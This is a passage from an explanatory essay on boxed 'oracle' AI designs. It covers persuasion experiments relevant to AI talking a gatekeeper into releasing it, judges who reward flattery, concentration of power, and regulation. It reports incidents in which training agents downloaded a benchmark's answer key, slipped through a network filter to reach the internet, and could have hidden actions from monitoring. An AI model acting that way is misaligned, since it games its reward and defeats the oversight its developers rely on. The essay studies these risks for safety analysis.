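Several designs don't need a trustworthy gatekeeper, and some don't need a good judge either. All of them still depend on the owner, who can usually change or switch off the AI's restraints.

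### Talking a gatekeeper round

Armstrong's worst-case model assumes that an oracle can find a message that makes people release it. In informal role-play games, people playing a confined AI have sometimes persuaded the person guarding them to let them out, but this evidence is anecdotal.

The evidence about persuasion in general is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

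| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two days of coaching, where they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual debater's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average effect.

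In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This gives some support to narrowing an oracle's output channel. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so designers who want to prevent persuasion would need a much tighter limit, such as a short list of allowed answers.

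It is unclear how far these results apply to a guarded box, because changing someone's opinion of a policy by 14 points is very different from getting a trained guard to break a rule. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with a stranger. They had no instructions to resist, and in the first three experiments they lost nothing by changing their minds. A gatekeeper would know that the AI might try to get out, and could have strict rules and a colleague who also has to agree to any release.

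However, a gatekeeper might talk to an AI every day for years, far longer than in these experiments. Knowing that the messages come from an AI may not help the gatekeeper much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Designers might also try to protect gatekeepers by telling the AI nothing about them, but the evidence that this would help is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found that personalisation had only small effects.

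Even a very reliable gatekeeper might eventually fail. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 500 chance of persuading the gatekeeper on duty during any one shift. With three shifts a day, the chance of a release within a year is about 89 per cent. If two gatekeepers have to agree, and the AI has to persuade each independently, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. But an argument that works on one may well work on the other, so the real figure would probably be higher. A design is safer if the AI has nothing to gain from release, as in several of the oracle designs.

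### Judges who reward what pleases them

If an AI's reward depends on a person's score, as BoMAI's does, it has an incentive to please that person. The persuasion experiments suggest that the person might not notice. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them on the web. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If people like these had scored the answers, they might have rewarded an AI for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

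Judges with more time and expertise would probably do better, and they could use a fact-checking program like the researchers'. Such a program helps with claims that other people have already investigated, but it would help much less with a proposal for a new cancer treatment.

Replacing the judge with a program removes the problem of flattery, but the AI may look for weaknesses in the program. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent guessed that the task came from a well-known benchmark. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from a stored copy of the web, then searched the questions for the answer. A counterfactual oracle that makes forecasts would avoid this problem, since no answer key exists until the event has happened, but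 it could still exploit a fault in the scorer.

### Readers who stop checking

If an oracle is usually right, its users may come to see no point in testing its answers, ignoring them or asking someone else. Suppose an oracle diagnoses 98 per cent of patients correctly, and a doctor working alone diagnoses 90 per cent correctly. If she overrules the oracle whenever they disagree, her patients get only 90 per cent accuracy. She does better by always accepting its diagnosis, but then her review adds nothing, and she would also accept a deliberately harmful diagnosis if the oracle gave one to a patient.

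The reviewer's work is useful only if she has a separate way to find the oracle's mistakes, such as a blood test. The hospital also has to keep paying for the test after hundreds of results have matched the oracle's answers. The reasons Scientist AI gives would help only if she could spot their errors and omissions.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of an essay arguing for AI as a tool under human control, says that people should be deeply involved in what a system does and should not delegate important decisions to it. A doctor who signs every diagnosis without being able to question it has in effect delegated those decisions, even though she is involved in each one.

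The influence of a single conversation seems to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But people would consult a useful oracle repeatedly, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of multiple conversations accumulate.

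### Honest answers and the owner's power

An oracle could be truthful, have no goals and never leave its box, and still make its owner far more powerful than anyone else. The owner could ask which shares to buy before a crash, or which weaknesses in a rival country's power grid remain unrepaired, and the danger grows with the accuracy of the answers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an oracle could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.

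*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. People who want to take over a country have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI systems could do much of what these people do and might obey whoever controls them. The paper also warns that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, or could secretly make widely used systems loyal to themselves.

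Keep The Future Human describes a similar danger on a smaller scale. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and convince them to do something plainly illegal and wrong. A capable, obedient AI could remove that obstacle.

This argument is weaker for oracles than for agents. An oracle can help plan a coup, but people still have to carry it out, and any of them can refuse or warn others. An owner with a million agents may need very few people. Limiting an AI to answering questions therefore gives society some protection from the AI's owner, although the owner could ask the oracle how to build an agent.

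The supplier of an AI could also gain influence without misusing any particular answer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to a highly persuasive AI, the company supplying it could decide which positions it will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with richer rivals, so the technology may not concentrate power overall.

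### Shared control and its costs

One remedy is to prevent anyone from using the oracle alone. Suppose five people hold keys, and three must approve each question. If each is 10 per cent likely to be willing to misuse the oracle, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9 per cent. But if each keyholder is out of reach 20 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent of urgent questions will have to wait because fewer than three are available. The protection would also mostly disappear if one owner could appoint all five.

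Another remedy is to log every question and have an independent reviewer read the log, which the owner must be unable to edit. The reviewer might notice that someone had asked fifty harmless-looking questions about the same power station. The log would be sensitive, because questions reveal things like a company's plans or a patient's illness. Reviewers who read the questions only afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, but reading them first delays every answer.

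Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend clear rules against AI systems helping with coups, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent groups. However, Keep The Future Human warns that sharing could go too far, because if developers publish a model for anyone to modify, people can remove its safeguards. The essay suggests public or non-profit AI developers, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. These would spread control without requiring anyone to publish the most dangerous models. But a government that owned a powerful AI could use it to stay in power, so it would need independent oversight as much as a company would.

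### Whether an oracle would stay an oracle

An owner with good intentions might still give up the restrictions to compete. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will tend to turn tools into agents. An AI that can act does more, better and faster, than one that has to wait for a person. If a clerk has to enter every trade that a bank's oracle recommends, a rival bank whose AI trades directly will get better prices. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

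Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, accepts that people have an economic incentive to build agents but doesn't think this makes oracles pointless. He suggests that people could use a safe oracle to design a more powerful one, or to work out how to build a safe agent. He also argues that every kind of safe AI has this incentive problem. A low-impact agent, for example, is less effective than an unrestricted one, so someone will always be tempted to remove the restriction. He thinks people will have to agree at some point not to build the more dangerous version, and that oracles would be a good place to stop.

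Byrnes expects such an agreement to be easier to keep for oracles than for safe agents. A rogue employee could make a safe agent dangerous by deleting the code that restrains it. Turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work, though he is unsure how much. Compliance would also be easier to check for oracles. An inspector could look at whether an AI does anything except put pixels on a screen, but would find it much harder to decide how low an impact is low enough.

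The argument assumes that somebody has already built a capable and honest oracle. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post was old, had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

Readers of the post doubted that the line would stay clear. One pointed out that people might technically remain in charge of decisions but have little influence on them, and that in high-frequency trading, removing the person gives an advantage by saving time. A government or company could also argue that each upgrade to its system was too small to count as crossing the line. Another reader asked about a voice assistant that can give a weather forecast and also call a hospital. Byrnes replied that it would be an agent, so by his definition adding a telephone connection is enough to turn an oracle into an agent.

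### OpenAI's pause on tool use

By 2026 the leading companies were already selling agents, so the practical question was whether they would restrict them again. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later let some of this work resume under tighter limits. OpenAI said the higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays. Its extra monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

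OpenAI imposed a second pause in September. On 20 September, the agent trying to identify a person from a blog post found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, IANS reports. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more security testing.

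Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents in training can again use browsers and run code, but in a sealed environment with a stored copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would have to achieve.

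Gwern's argument seems partly right about this case. OpenAI kept developing agents, including some that browse websites and use apps for customers. The broadest restriction lasted less than two weeks, and the company decided when to lift it. On 17 November it released two new models for professional use and for building into other products, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). But the company accepted substantial costs despite competition, and its ban on internet access during training was still in force when it announced that training had resumed.

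Armstrong also assumes that the box has no technical flaws, and the episode shows how demanding that assumption is. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as recording measurements and checking identities. Agents testing the company's defences found a way to get limited internet access through almost every one of these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Separately, a review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the reviewers had not verified this.

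Companies might also keep their strongest models to themselves. Exame reports that people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic described this as one option for future models. Restricting access this way would reduce public misuse but give the companies the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

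### Limits set by law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. This could happen even if every company would prefer a safer market. Suppose two companies each choose whether to sell an oracle or an agent, and one of them expects these yearly profits:

| The company's choice | If its rival sells an oracle | If its rival sells an agent |
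|---|---|---|
| Sell an oracle | 10 | 4 |
| Sell an agent | 14 | 8 |

Whatever its rival does, the company earns 4 more by selling an agent. If the rival faces the same choice, both sell agents and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both sold oracles. A law can change this if the expected fine for selling an agent is above 4. The fine itself then has to be above 8 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 40 if they catch only one in ten. A rule that inspectors can easily check, like the one Byrnes proposed, therefore needs much smaller fines.

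The main proposals of late 2026 concern how capable AI becomes and how developers test it, more than whether it acts or only answers. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on a common limit to their models' capability until they can monitor them better. One measure of capability he suggested is how well a model predicts text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that companies use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this measure. Pachocki therefore favours combining several measures.

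Amodei outlined possible legislation eight days later. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require independent safety tests and allow the government to block models it considered unsafe. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. He rejected a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

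Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law, including postponing the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, as Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its CEO, wanted to slow. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set and enforce the limits, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

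A law that restricted AI to answering questions would be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, but it could ban many products that people already use. Byrnes wanted to outlaw only agents with a general understanding of the world, not simpler robots and automated systems, but he was not sure where to draw the line. A national law would also leave foreign competitors free to sell agents, and officials could abuse the power to block models.

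### Keeping the ability to correct the AI

A design that protects an AI from manipulation can also make it harder for people to correct. Readers' opinions of an answer don't affect a counterfactual oracle's reward, so readers can't correct the oracle by telling it that an answer was bad. If the designers chose the wrong measure, someone has to change the scoring, and that person could also change it for a bad purpose.

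The conflict is sharper for an AI that refuses orders it considers an abuse of power. It might refuse to help with a coup, but it might also mistake a legitimate shutdown order for an attempt to seize control. Anthropic gives human oversight a high priority. According to Exame, the document that guides the training of its Claude models includes an instruction to preserve people's means of supervising AI. This makes sense if developers might unknowingly have trained the wrong values into a model. The company acknowledges that a written instruction does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

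An incident at OpenAI in September supports keeping people able to intervene. The company said the reward signal had correctly penalized the agent's behaviour, but the agent reached the internet anyway. People then stopped the training run, which the reward signal alone would not have done, and decided not to resume training that model.

Designers can reduce the conflict by making it easier to stop an AI than to give it more freedom. BoMAI's proposed second observer can only end the episode, so an AI that manipulated this person still could not use them to gain reward. OpenAI has a similar rule for its most serious security alerts. According to Help Net Security, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Designers could also require several people to approve any new tool or internet connection.

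This arrangement also has drawbacks. An owner could stop an oracle to suppress an unwelcome answer, and stopping a system that runs a hospital could kill patients. Stopping a faulty AI does not repair it, so somebody must still be able to change its goals, and that person could give it worse ones.
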